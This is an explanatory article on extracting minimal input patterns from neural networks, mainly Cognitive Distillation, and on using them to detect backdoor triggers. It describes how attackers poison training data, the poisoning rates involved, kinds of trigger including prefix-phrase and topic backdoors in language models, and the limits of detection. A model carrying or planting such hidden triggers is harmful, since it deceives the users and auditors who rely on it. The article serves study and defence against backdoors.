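# Minimal input patterns as explanations of neural networks, and whether they reveal backdoor triggers

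## Minimal input patterns and backdoors

A minimal input pattern is a small part of an input that is enough for a neural network to give the same output as it gave for the whole input. The pattern can be a patch or scattered pixels in a photograph, or a few words in a sentence. Researchers extract these patterns to explain individual decisions and to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a network give an output an attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger.

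*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) describes an image classifier that labels any photograph with a small yellow square on it "tench", a freshwater fish. It labels a photograph of a harvester in a field "harvester", but changes the label to "tench" when the square is added to the bottom right corner. There is no fish in the picture, so the pixels the network needed for that answer are presumably those of the square. A procedure that found those pixels without prior knowledge of the square would both explain the decision and reveal the backdoor.

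### Masks and replacement values

An image classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The outputs of a late layer, such as the last convolutional layer, are called deep features. They are a condensed description of the image, which the network uses to classify it. The final layer turns the deep features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A last function rescales the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

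To find out whether some part of an image is enough, one keeps that part, takes the rest away and runs the network again. A mask does the bookkeeping: it is an array m with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 1 means that the pixel stays and 0 that it goes. Since a standard network cannot accept an image with holes in it, something has to fill the gaps. That filler is the replacement value, δ, and the network receives

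m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

where x is the original image and ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask size is the sum of the mask's values (its L1 norm), so a small number means that little of the image was left.

The choice of the filler δ matters because a network can treat even black pixels as information. With a black filler, an important pixel that was already black would also look the same whether or not the mask kept it. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) found that filling with zeros moved predictions more than filling with the average of the data, and so used the average. Cognitive Distillation, the method in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), draws a new random colour at every step of its search.

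No filler is neutral, because a half-erased photograph resembles nothing in the training data and the network's response to it may mislead. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) make this objection in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They also sort the existing tests by whether the kept part must preserve the network's prediction with one fixed filler, with most fillers drawn at random from some distribution, or with every possible filler within a set range.

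"The same output" must also be defined. The loosest test requires only the same label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of its pixels keeps the label, but with a confidence of 0.04. Other researchers require 90% of the original confidence, and Cognitive Distillation is designed to reproduce all the logits or the deep features. These tests yield patterns of different sizes from the same image and network.

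### Sufficient and necessary parts

A part of an input is sufficient if keeping only that part preserves the output, and necessary if removing it changes the output. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" if feature 3 is present, or if features 1 and 2 are both present. For an input with all three features, feature 3 is sufficient, and so are features 1 and 2 together. But no single feature is necessary, because removing feature 3 leaves the pair, and removing feature 1 or 2 leaves feature 3. Changing the answer requires removing feature 3 and at least one of the others. The fact that feature 3 is sufficient therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

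Suppose feature 3 is the yellow square, and features 1 and 2 are the fins and scales of a real tench. A photograph of a tench with the square on it has two minimal patterns: the square alone, which reveals the backdoor, and the fins and scales together, which look innocent. A method may return either one, depending on how it searches. Carter and colleagues address this by extracting one sufficient subset, masking it out and searching the remaining features, repeating until what remains no longer supports the decision. For either-or rules like this one, their procedure returns all the alternatives.

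"Minimal" has two senses here. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal explanations, from which no feature can be removed without invalidating the explanation, from cardinally minimal ones, which have the fewest features possible. In the toy rule, both patterns are subset-minimal, but only feature 3 on its own is cardinally minimal. Finding the smallest pattern is mostly infeasible for real networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, even with one fixed filler, and that getting reasonably close to the smallest pattern is also hard. Practical methods delete features greedily or adjust a mask by gradient descent, so the pattern they find may not be the smallest.

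Photographs can have several minimal patterns, though how often they do is less clear. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 patches. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that kept 90% of a network's confidence. When the sets could not share any patches, their widest search found one set for 79% of images and two for 15%. When two sets could share one patch, the proportion of images with only one set fell to 59%. The paper also reports averages of 1.87 and 4.51 sets per image, which are hard to reconcile with these percentages. The safe reading is that a sizeable minority of images have more than one set.

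A sufficient pattern also doesn't guarantee that the label will stay the same as more of the image is restored, a problem the toy rule does not capture. Kelly and Chockler took a set of pixels that a network labelled "ladybug", the same label it gave the whole photograph. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from that photograph changed the label to a kind of newt.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

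The usual route is to poison the training data. The definition in NIST's *backdoor poisoning attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers any poisoning that makes a model show "an adversary-selected behaviour" when inputs follow a particular pattern. In the plainest version the attacker takes some training images, stamps the trigger on them, changes their labels to the class that the backdoor is to force (the target class) and puts them back. Lin and colleagues write the stamping as

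x' = (1 − M)x + M·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x' the poisoned one. Δ holds the trigger's pixels, and M marks where they go. For the yellow square, M is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. The attacker chooses M as part of the attack. It is different from the m in the earlier mathematics, which the person looking for an explanation chooses.

During ordinary training, the network learns to associate the square with the label "tench", because that is the easiest way to fit the poisoned examples. In a subtler variant, the clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the images and leaves the labels correct.

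The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, and it can be very low. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed around 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 to put a backdoor in a face recognition system. Research on defences mostly uses far higher rates. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common.

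Backdoor attacks are measured by attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, and clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because a drop in clean accuracy would alert the model's buyer. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to label a stop sign bearing a yellow Post-it note as a speed limit sign. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

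Attack success rate can overstate a backdoor's effect in two ways. First, a model can label a photograph of a tench "tench" without any backdoor, so careful work, such as *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), counts only inputs from outside the target class. Second, the rate can be above zero even without a backdoor, because some classes look alike. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that models trained on entirely clean labels still classified 6.1% of dog images containing the trigger as "cat", compared with 0.1% of truck images containing the trigger as "deer", because dogs and cats look similar.

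### Kinds of trigger

The yellow square and the Post-it note are patches, the simplest kind of trigger. Other triggers cover the whole image. Chen and colleagues blended a faint Hello Kitty cartoon into photographs of faces, which is the stamping formula with M set to the same small value at every pixel. A style filter such as Instagram's Nashville shifts the colours of the whole image, and the WaNet attack warps the image's geometry very slightly. The stamping formula doesn't fit a filter or a warp because neither has pixels of its own to cut out, and it is unclear what would count as "the part of the image with the trigger".

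In language models the trigger is often a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities and normally ignores a user's wrong guess. After poisoning, it agrees with the guess whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this sort has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which nine tokens of Latin (words or pieces of words) switch the output from English to French.

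A trigger can also be a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers attacks in which any question about the attacker's chosen subject triggers the behaviour, however it is worded, so many different sets of words would be sufficient patterns. It also covers a composite attack that scatters several key phrases across the prompt and triggers the behaviour only when all of them are present, so a sufficient pattern has to include every phrase.

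Abad and colleagues found that researchers test most defences mainly on visible patches. These are the easiest triggers to identify from a minimal pattern, and results on them are weak evidence about triggers that warp an image or depend on a text's topic.

### Three detection tasks and two scores

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different tasks. Sample detection looks for poisoned examples in a dataset, or for triggered inputs as they arrive. Model detection determines whether a network is backdoored. Trigger recovery tries to reconstruct the trigger itself, and is called trigger inversion when it works by optimisation from the model alone, without any triggered inputs.

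Detecting triggered inputs, detecting backdoored models and recovering the trigger are separate tasks, and a method that succeeds at one may fail at the others. A detector may flag the right images because their masks are unusually small, even though the masks show nothing a person would recognise as the trigger. A method can also correctly identify a backdoored model without revealing what activates the backdoor. Minimal patterns fit the detection of triggered inputs most naturally, because extracting a pattern requires an input. An auditor who has a backdoored model but only clean images has no triggered decision to explain.

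The usual score for sample detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoor sample as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The score does not depend on how rare backdoor samples are, because each comparison uses one sample of each kind.

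The auditor's workload depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images carry a trigger, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the clean images. It then flags 495 clean images, so only 15% of the flagged images are poisoned. If half of the 10,000 images were poisoned, about 95% of the flagged images would be poisoned, but the detector's AUROC would be the same. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does change with the poisoning rate. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, recall is the share of poisoned samples that are flagged, and AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the poisoning rate, which is 1% in the first example.

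*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not always the better measure when the cases of interest are rare, although many researchers believe it is. In backdoor detection, an AUPRC means little unless the poisoning rate is reported with it, and a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

### From pattern to trigger

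The argument for using minimal patterns to find backdoors is that a network's output on a triggered input depends on the trigger and not on the rest of the input. The minimal pattern of that input should therefore be small and show the trigger. The underlying idea, as Huang and colleagues put it, is that the link a network learns between a trigger and its target class is much simpler than the links it learns between natural objects and their names.

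This argument requires the pattern to be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on. The toy rule and the ladybug already give some reason for caution. A pattern can pass the sufficiency test and still be only one of several that would produce the same answer, or it can owe its effect to the strange, half-erased image used in the test.

The argument also holds only if clean decisions need more of the input than triggered ones, since otherwise a small mask would not distinguish the two. How much clean decisions need depends heavily on the test. On ordinary photographs, Kelly and Chockler found that an average of 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, was enough to keep the label. Lin and colleagues planted square triggers of up to 60 pixels a side, or 3,600 pixels, so a pattern containing the whole of such a trigger would be larger than the average clean one. When Kelly and Chockler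 required the pixels to be necessary as well as sufficient, and to restore the original confidence, the average rose to about 53% of the image. A small mask is therefore evidence of a trigger only if the same test, with the same replacement value, produces clearly larger masks on clean images.

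## How Cognitive Distillation extracts a pattern from one image

Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest mask that leaves a network's output nearly unchanged. Huang and colleagues built it to find poisoned images, which they recognise by the size of the mask. Extracting a mask requires one image and full access to the network, because the search uses gradients. It doesn't require a class label, clean images for comparison or a guess about what a trigger might look like.

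### The objective

For an image x and a network f, the method looks for the mask m that makes this sum as small as possible:

|f(x) − f(x_cp)| + α|m| + β·TV(m)

Here x_cp is the cognitive pattern, which comes from the masking formula given earlier:

x_cp = x·m + (1 − m)·δ

The term |f(x) − f(x_cp)| measures the change in the network's output. If f gives ten logits, the term is the sum of ten absolute differences, so it is zero only when all ten logits match, not just the highest one. It is also positive when the pattern makes the network more confident than the original image did.

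The term α|m|, the mask size multiplied by a constant α, penalizes each pixel the mask keeps. Roughly, a pixel is worth keeping only if removing it would change the output by more than α.

TV(m) is the total variation of the mask, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values, and the constant β sets its weight. Suppose a mask keeps three pixels in a row of ten. If the three are side by side in the middle, the mask value changes twice along the row, from 0 to 1 and back. If they are scattered, it changes up to six times. The mask size is 3 in both cases, but the total variation penalty is up to three times as large for the scattered pixels.

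Each pixel has one mask value, which applies to all three colour channels. At each step, a single filler colour δ fills every masked-out area of the image.

### The search

Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 2^1024 possible all-or-nothing masks, too many to try. Cognitive Distillation instead finds a mask by gradient descent, which is why mask values can lie between 0 and 1.

The method runs the network once on the original image and stores the output. It then assigns every pixel an unrestricted number and passes these numbers through a rescaled tanh function, so that each mask value lies between 0 and 1. At each step it draws a new random colour, builds the cognitive pattern, runs the network on it and computes the sum above. Backpropagation, which is also used in ordinary training, shows which way to change each pixel's number to lower the sum. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, then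 updates the numbers. The network's weights stay fixed. The search returns the mask after 100 steps.

The CD-L variant preserves the logits, and the CD-F variant preserves the deep features. Both use β = 10. For CD-L, α is 0.01 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and 0.001 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For CD-F, α is a tenth of these values. The usage example in the repository *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"* has the CD-L settings for small images.

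Under CD-L, the formula gives a penalty of 1,024 × 0.01, or about 10, for keeping a whole CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels, so the penalty for keeping all of it is about 50, even with the lower weight per pixel. The right settings depend on the data. For an experiment on photographs of faces, Huang and colleagues raised β to 1,000 and the number of steps to 300.

### Why the filler changes colour and the mask is smooth

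Huang and colleagues justify the design by starting with a simpler objective and adding to it. The simplest version replaces the pixels outside the mask with black and has no smoothness term. They tested it on clean images and on images with a BadNets trigger, a small patch of light and dark pixels. The mask kept the patch's white pixels but dropped the dark ones, because replacing them with black barely changed the image. The same error could affect dark parts of a horse and a peacock in the clean images.

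The filler changes to a new random colour at every step, so no pixel can match it for long. The mask then included the black pixels of the trigger, and the dark parts of the animals could also count as important.

Adding the smoothness term made the masks outline the main object. The evidence for these steps is example pictures, but Huang and colleagues did test how β affects the detection of poisoned images, and found that varying it from 1 to 100 made little difference. The term therefore mainly helps people looking at the mask, though it may also mislead them. A penalty on scattered pixels tends to fill in the gaps between them, whether or not the network needed what lies there, so a horse-shaped mask may suggest that the network used the whole horse when it used only parts of it.

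### A four-pixel example

The objective is easy to solve by hand for a made-up network with four pixels, each black (0) or white (1). The first three pixels belong to an object and the fourth is a trigger. The network has two logits:

object = 2(x1 + x2 + x3)(1 − x4)

target = 6·x4

The clean image (1, 1, 1, 0) has logits of 6 for the object and 0 for the target. The trigger is a white fourth pixel, which makes the image (1, 1, 1, 1) and changes the logits to 0 and 6. This example uses a black filler, sets α to 0.5 and omits the smoothness term. Each cell below gives the change in output plus the penalty on the mask's size.

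| Pixels kept | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 1 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 + 1.5 = **1.5** | 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 |
| 4 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 0 + 0.5 = **0.5** |
| all four | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The best mask keeps the three object pixels in the clean image, with an objective value of 1.5, and only the trigger in the triggered image, with a value of 0.5. Intermediate mask values don't lower the objective in either case. The triggered image contains the same object, but the object pixels don't affect the output when the trigger is present, so the search drops them.

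The gap in mask size depends on preserving the logits. If the test required only the same label, one object pixel would be enough for the clean image, because it gives the object a score of 2 against 0. Both images would then have a mask of size 1, so mask size would not distinguish them.

The example also shows the weakness of a black filler. The clean image's score depends on the fourth pixel being dark, but the mask leaves that pixel out because the filler is dark too. If the filler were instead a random shade, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, dropping the fourth pixel of the clean image would change the output by 6 on average. The best mask for the clean image would then keep all four pixels, while the best mask for the triggered image would still keep only one.

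Whether the method works depends on α, the penalty for each pixel kept in the mask. Each object pixel in the clean image contributes 2 units to the output, and the trigger contributes 6. With a black filler and α below 2, the clean mask has 3 pixels and the triggered mask has 1, as in the table. With α between 2 and 6, the penalty exceeds each object pixel's contribution, so the clean mask is empty, while the triggered mask still has one pixel. A detector that flags small masks would then flag the clean image. With α above 6, both masks are empty.

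Real networks have no such sharp thresholds, but Huang and colleagues describe the same difficulty. Clean and poisoned images become hard to tell apart if the mask removes too many or too few pixels. On CIFAR-10, detection stayed stable for α between 0.005 and 0.05. They advise choosing α so that the pattern focuses on the main object, if necessary by looking at a few examples. That is sensible for detection, but it weakens the mask as an explanation, because if α was adjusted until the masks covered the objects, their doing so is poor evidence that the network relies on those objects.

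### Comparison with LIME and Meaningful Perturbation

Two earlier methods are close enough to Cognitive Distillation that Huang and colleagues compare the objectives side by side. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, mainly look for the smallest region whose deletion makes a chosen class's score collapse. Writing f_c for the score of class c and x_m for the masked image, they minimise

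λ|1 − m| + f_c(x_m)

The first part keeps the deleted area small, and the second lowers the class score. Huang and colleagues restate the formula with a loss that is low when the class is preserved, but deleting nothing would minimise that version, so the original formula is the better guide. Meaningful Perturbation is therefore a search for what must be deleted to lose the class, whereas Cognitive Distillation is a search for what can be kept without losing the output.

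Preservation and deletion methods give different results when either of two features in an image is enough to produce the label. In the earlier example of a real tench with a yellow square on it, keeping only the square preserves the label. To change the label, a deletion method has to remove the square and also damage the fish.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because Fong and Vedaldi also define a "preservation game" that minimises λ|m| − f_c(x_m) and so looks for a small region that keeps the score high. Cognitive Distillation differs from that version by matching the output instead of maximising one score. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) show a photograph of a porcupine in which about 15% of the image scores higher than the whole. Maximising the score favours such a region, while Cognitive Distillation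 penalises the extra confidence.

Huang and colleagues also stress that their method needs no class label, and that Meaningful Perturbation would need to be given the backdoor class in advance. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, since one can use whichever class the network predicts. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) gives the network's most likely class as an example of a class to explain. Not needing labels matters more for CD-F, which can work on a network that has no classes.

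LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random selections of these patches and records the network's score for one class each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients show which patches count for or against the class. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g approximates the network's class score f near the image x, π_x defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity.

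LIME uses only the network's outputs, so unlike Cognitive Distillation, it works on a model whose internals are secret. But LIME's user chooses the number of patches in advance (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image example), so the size of the explanation doesn't measure how much of the input the network needed. Huang and colleagues use that amount for detection.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image and no single patch is responsible. A backdoor triggered by an Instagram filter works the same way. Cognitive Distillation's masks are finer than LIME's patches, but they too can only mark locations in the image. Wagner and colleagues partly address this by giving each colour channel its own mask value, which can show that a network depends on a particular colour.

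### What a mask shows

A mask from Cognitive Distillation marks one region of the image that was roughly enough to preserve the network's output when flat random colours replaced the rest, under one setting of the per-pixel penalty. Each of these conditions limits what an auditor can conclude from the mask.

The pattern preserves the output only roughly, because the objective weighs preserving the output against keeping the pattern small and sets no minimum for how much of the output must survive. In the four-pixel example with α = 3, the method returns an empty mask for the clean image and the object's score falls from 6 to 0, but the procedure doesn't flag this. Running the network on the finished pattern and comparing its output with the original output would detect the problem. This check should use the same kind of background as the search, which used random colours. The published code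 instead produces its pattern by multiplying the image by the mask, which puts the kept pixels on black.

Mask size is also ambiguous. A size of 100 can mean 100 pixels kept in full or 200 pixels half blended with the filler. Fong and colleagues object to this type of objective because output, size and smoothness have no common unit, and changing their weights produces different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area of the mask, find the best mask of that area, and repeat for other areas until they have the smallest one that reaches a required score. The result is easy to interpret but requires several searches per image. With Cognitive Distillation, an auditor can compare mask sizes only between images processed with the same α and β on the same network.

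A mask depends on the network as well as the image, because it describes the network's response to that image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method closely related to Cognitive Distillation, which can preserve a class probability or various internal representations. Different architectures often relied on different regions of the same image, although the masks preserved their outputs about equally well.

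The flat-colour test is closest to the test with randomly drawn fillers in Bassan and colleagues' classification, but its fillers are all solid colours. A pattern that passes it may fail on a more complicated background, such as another photograph. A working trigger should also work on those backgrounds, because the attacker trained the network to respond to it on many different pictures.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

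A cognitive pattern is a synthetic image that might consist of scattered, half-transparent pixels on a solid purple background. The earlier warning about half-erased photographs therefore applies to it too.

Searching for a mask makes the problem worse than masking at random does, because the search can settle on any odd input that gives the desired output. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that freely optimising an input quickly produces one unlike the network's training data, where the network's behaviour is unpredictable. Fong and Vedaldi had already seen this with masks. In one example, a mask meant to delete a pole instead added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky, and the network stopped recognising the image. Noise and constant colours caused such artifacts more easily than blurring did. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by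 using a coarse mask, shifting it randomly by a few pixels during the search and penalising total variation. Cognitive Distillation also penalises total variation, and it varies its filler colours, but its mask has full resolution and it fills with colour rather than blur, which makes artifacts more likely.

In a more striking failure, Wagner and colleagues started with an empty image, added pixels from a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and found a mask that made a network classify the result as a limousine. When they prevented neurons from responding more strongly to the masked image than to the original, the limousine result disappeared. Such a result is less likely with Cognitive Distillation, because it has to reproduce the network's original scores for every class rather than target a class that someone picked. It could still return scattered pixels that produce those scores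 for a reason unrelated to the original decision.

A very small pattern on a flat background can produce a confident label without depicting anything. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) changed up to 2% of the pixels on a blank canvas, and an image classifier's confidence in an arbitrary class rose steadily. They could choose pixels to raise that confidence, whereas a mask can only keep or fade what is already in the photograph.

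The choice of filler adds to the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that researchers choose fillers that look empty to people, but that what counts as empty for a network depends on its training. A filler of zero also isn't always the same colour. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) inserts its zero filler after preprocessing, so it isn't necessarily black, and in Wagner and colleagues' work zero is grey.

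Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show how much can depend on the choice of filler. Using several different fillers, they computed minimal sets of pixels that kept the label "ibex" for a photograph of an ibex. None of the sets contained any part of the animal, and the same happened with a platypus. Across three networks and three datasets, no filler was consistently best. These sets only had to keep the label, which is a weaker requirement than Cognitive Distillation's, but they are a reason not to assume that a sufficient region is what the network recognised.

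Chanchal and colleagues avoid fillers by leaving the image unchanged and setting to zero, at each layer, the internal signals that come from the masked area. For the ibex and the platypus, the resulting sets did include part of the animal. The sets also kept their label on more solid-colour backgrounds than sets found with ordinary fillers. They were much less reliable when the background was another photograph. Sets required to retain 90% of the original confidence kept their label on only about 20% of those backgrounds. The method currently works only for convolutional networks, and signals can leak across the edge of the mask.

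Another approach is to make the filler look more natural. SEAMS fills the gaps with blurred and distorted copies of the image being explained, which avoids flat patches of colour. But *Back to the Baseline* warns that if a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, replacing the snow with a reconstruction of the same snow removes nothing. The same problem would arise with a backdoor triggered by a colour filter. A blurred copy of the photograph still has the filter's tint, so the trigger would remain in the filled areas, and the mask could shrink to almost nothing without showing where the trigger was. Random solid colours look less natural, but they do remove the tint.

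Masking can also push a network towards one particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This drift towards "healthy" was systematic, and they corrected it by training a small linear adjustment of the logits to make the network's answers on masked inputs match its answers on intact ones. On a range of medical data, this often worked at least as well as retraining the network. They did not test it on backdoored networks.

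This kind of drift could cause false alarms in Cognitive Distillation. If a network favours one class whenever most of the image is missing, very small masks may be enough to preserve its output on images of that class, even without a backdoor. Sridhar and colleagues measure the drift by comparing how often the network gives each label on intact and on randomly masked inputs. An auditor could make the same comparison with clean images and random solid colours before drawing conclusions from a cluster of small masks in one class.

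## Patterns extracted from poisoned images, and detection by mask size

The size of one mask means little on its own, so Huang and colleagues extracted masks from many clean and triggered images and examined which pixels the masks kept and how many.

### What the masks look like

The image experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%, once for each of 11 attacks. In the clean example, the mask kept a large region that matched the main object.

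Three of the attacks use small triggers. BadNets stamps a patch on the image, Trojan stamps a patch resembling a watermark, and Dynamic changes a few scattered pixels that differ from image to image. For these attacks, the mask picked out the key part of the trigger, and a person could see in the cognitive pattern what the attacker had added.

The other eight attacks change the whole image. Blend mixes in the Hello Kitty cartoon, SIG adds a repeating signal, WaNet warps the image, and Nashville applies the Instagram filter. DFST and Smooth alter the image's style. FC and CL add specially computed noise, and CL also adds a patch. The masks for these attacks kept only faint, scattered pixels that had little to do with the main object, even though the triggers cover the whole image. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network responded to only a small part of the trigger. They conjecture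 that a network does not need to memorise a whole trigger if a simple clue from it is enough to predict the target class.

The pattern therefore shows a patch trigger but usually not an image-wide one. Scattered pixels from a filtered photograph suggest that the network didn't need the object, but an auditor can't tell from them that the trigger is a filter. Since such a trigger covers the whole image, many different sets of pixels might be sufficient, and the choice between them may be arbitrary.

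### The missing comparison with clean networks

All of these masks come from backdoored networks. The clean example in the main figure comes from the BadNets network, and the appendix shows randomly selected clean and triggered images for each attacked network. This comparison can show that triggered images have smaller masks than clean images within a backdoored network, but not how large masks are in a network without a backdoor.

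A useful control would be to run the same triggered images through a network trained on clean data. If their masks were small there too, the cause would be the trigger's appearance, such as the high contrast of a patch, rather than a rule the network had learned. A second control would be to extract masks from clean images in a clean network, to learn what sizes are normal.

Two research groups have run the first control, but with signals other than mask size. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) switched off random units in a network (dropout) and recorded how often its predicted label changed. In a network trained on clean data, the labels of clean and triggered images changed at similar rates. In networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor, a suitable amount of dropout changed the labels of about 80% of clean images and almost no triggered images.

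In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead scaled up some of the network's internal parameters and measured its confidence in the original label. In clean networks, confidence fell at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. In backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but barely changed for triggered ones.

These results suggest that a network without the backdoor treats a triggered photograph as a slightly altered ordinary one. The photograph's mask would then probably be about as large as a clean image's, but neither group measured masks. The second control matters more to an auditor who doesn't know whether a network is backdoored, because some networks trained on clean data also confidently classify images from small, meaningless patterns.

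### Retraining on simplified triggers

To check that the small patterns matter, Huang and colleagues used the masks to simplify the triggers. They kept the trigger in a training image only where the mask value was above 0.05, and restored the clean pixels everywhere else:

x'_bd = m·x_bd + (1 − m)·x

Here x_bd is the triggered image, x is the clean original, and m is the mask with every value set to 0 or 1. For the eight image-wide attacks, masking reduced the trigger from the whole image to about 40% of it. Networks trained on the simplified images had nearly the same attack success rate as before, and the rate rose slightly for FC, SIG and WaNet.

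Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simplified triggers work as well as the originals. But the test images still contained the full trigger, so the experiment shows that 40% of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor that the full trigger can activate. It doesn't show that the original network relied only on those pixels. A direct test would run the original network on images containing only the simplified trigger.

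The design also leaves other explanations open. Each poisoned image has its own mask, so different images may have kept different parts of the trigger, and the 2,500 poisoned images together could have exposed the new network to most of it. The experiment also compares the simplified trigger with the full one, but not with a randomly chosen 40% of it. A faint cartoon or a repeating signal is highly redundant, so a random 40% might have worked equally well. If so, we could infer little from the result about the particular pixels the masks selected.

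The patterns for image-wide triggers can have a small mask size even when they spread over much of the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, the 40% figure corresponds to about 410 pixels. If each had a mask value of 0.1, the mask size would be only 41.

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) use a more direct test in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*. They too assume that a few pixels dominate the network's decision on a poisoned image. They use gradients to find those pixels and keep the ones that vary little across the suspicious images. They then paste the resulting pattern onto images from other classes, and discard it if the network assigns too few of them to the suspected target class. A pattern that passes can change the label by itself. The method is designed for triggers that are the same in every image, which excludes attacks such as Dynamic.

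### The mask-size rule

The detection rule flags an image if its mask size is at or below a threshold t. To screen images that arrive after training, the defender needs a small set of images known to be clean. The defender extracts their masks and calculates

t = μ − γσ

where μ is the average mask size, σ is the standard deviation, and γ sets the sensitivity. For example, if clean masks have an average size of 300 and a standard deviation of 80, the threshold is 220 with γ = 1 and 140 with γ = 2. A defender cleaning a training set may have no trusted images, and can instead look for masks far below the average or median of the whole set.

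The choice of γ largely determines the rate of false alarms. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 2% are more than two below. With γ = 1, CD-L flagged 11% to 17% of clean CIFAR-10 test images under ten of the eleven attacks, and about a third under the other attack, FC.

The rule would also flag some images in a dataset with no poisoning. AUROC can't measure this because it compares poisoned images with clean ones. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which tests two other detectors on medical images, includes a control with no poisoned images and notes that the false alarm rate can still be calculated there. Huang and colleagues' detection experiments have no such control. Without one, an auditor who finds a group of unusually small masks can't tell whether the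 group is larger than a clean dataset would produce.

Screening a training set is also slow. At 100 steps per image, screening the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 takes 5 million forward and backward passes through the network, compared with the 3 million used to train it for 60 epochs.

### Results across 12 attacks

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, but not in every combination. They used 11 of the attacks on CIFAR-10, only BadNets on GTSRB, and only BadNets and ISSBA on the ImageNet subset. ISSBA hides a different invisible trigger in each image. The poisoning rate was 5% throughout. The table gives average scores in percent for the two versions of Cognitive Distillation and five other detectors.

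| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, training data | AUROC, test data | AUPRC, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-L | Mask size, preserving logits | 96.45 | 94.90 | 76.78 |
| CD-F | Mask size, preserving deep features | 92.66 | 91.74 | 61.6 |
| Frequency | Traces in the image's frequency spectrum | 84.62 | 82.51 | – |
| ABL | How quickly the network learns the image | 83.61 | – | 36.35 |
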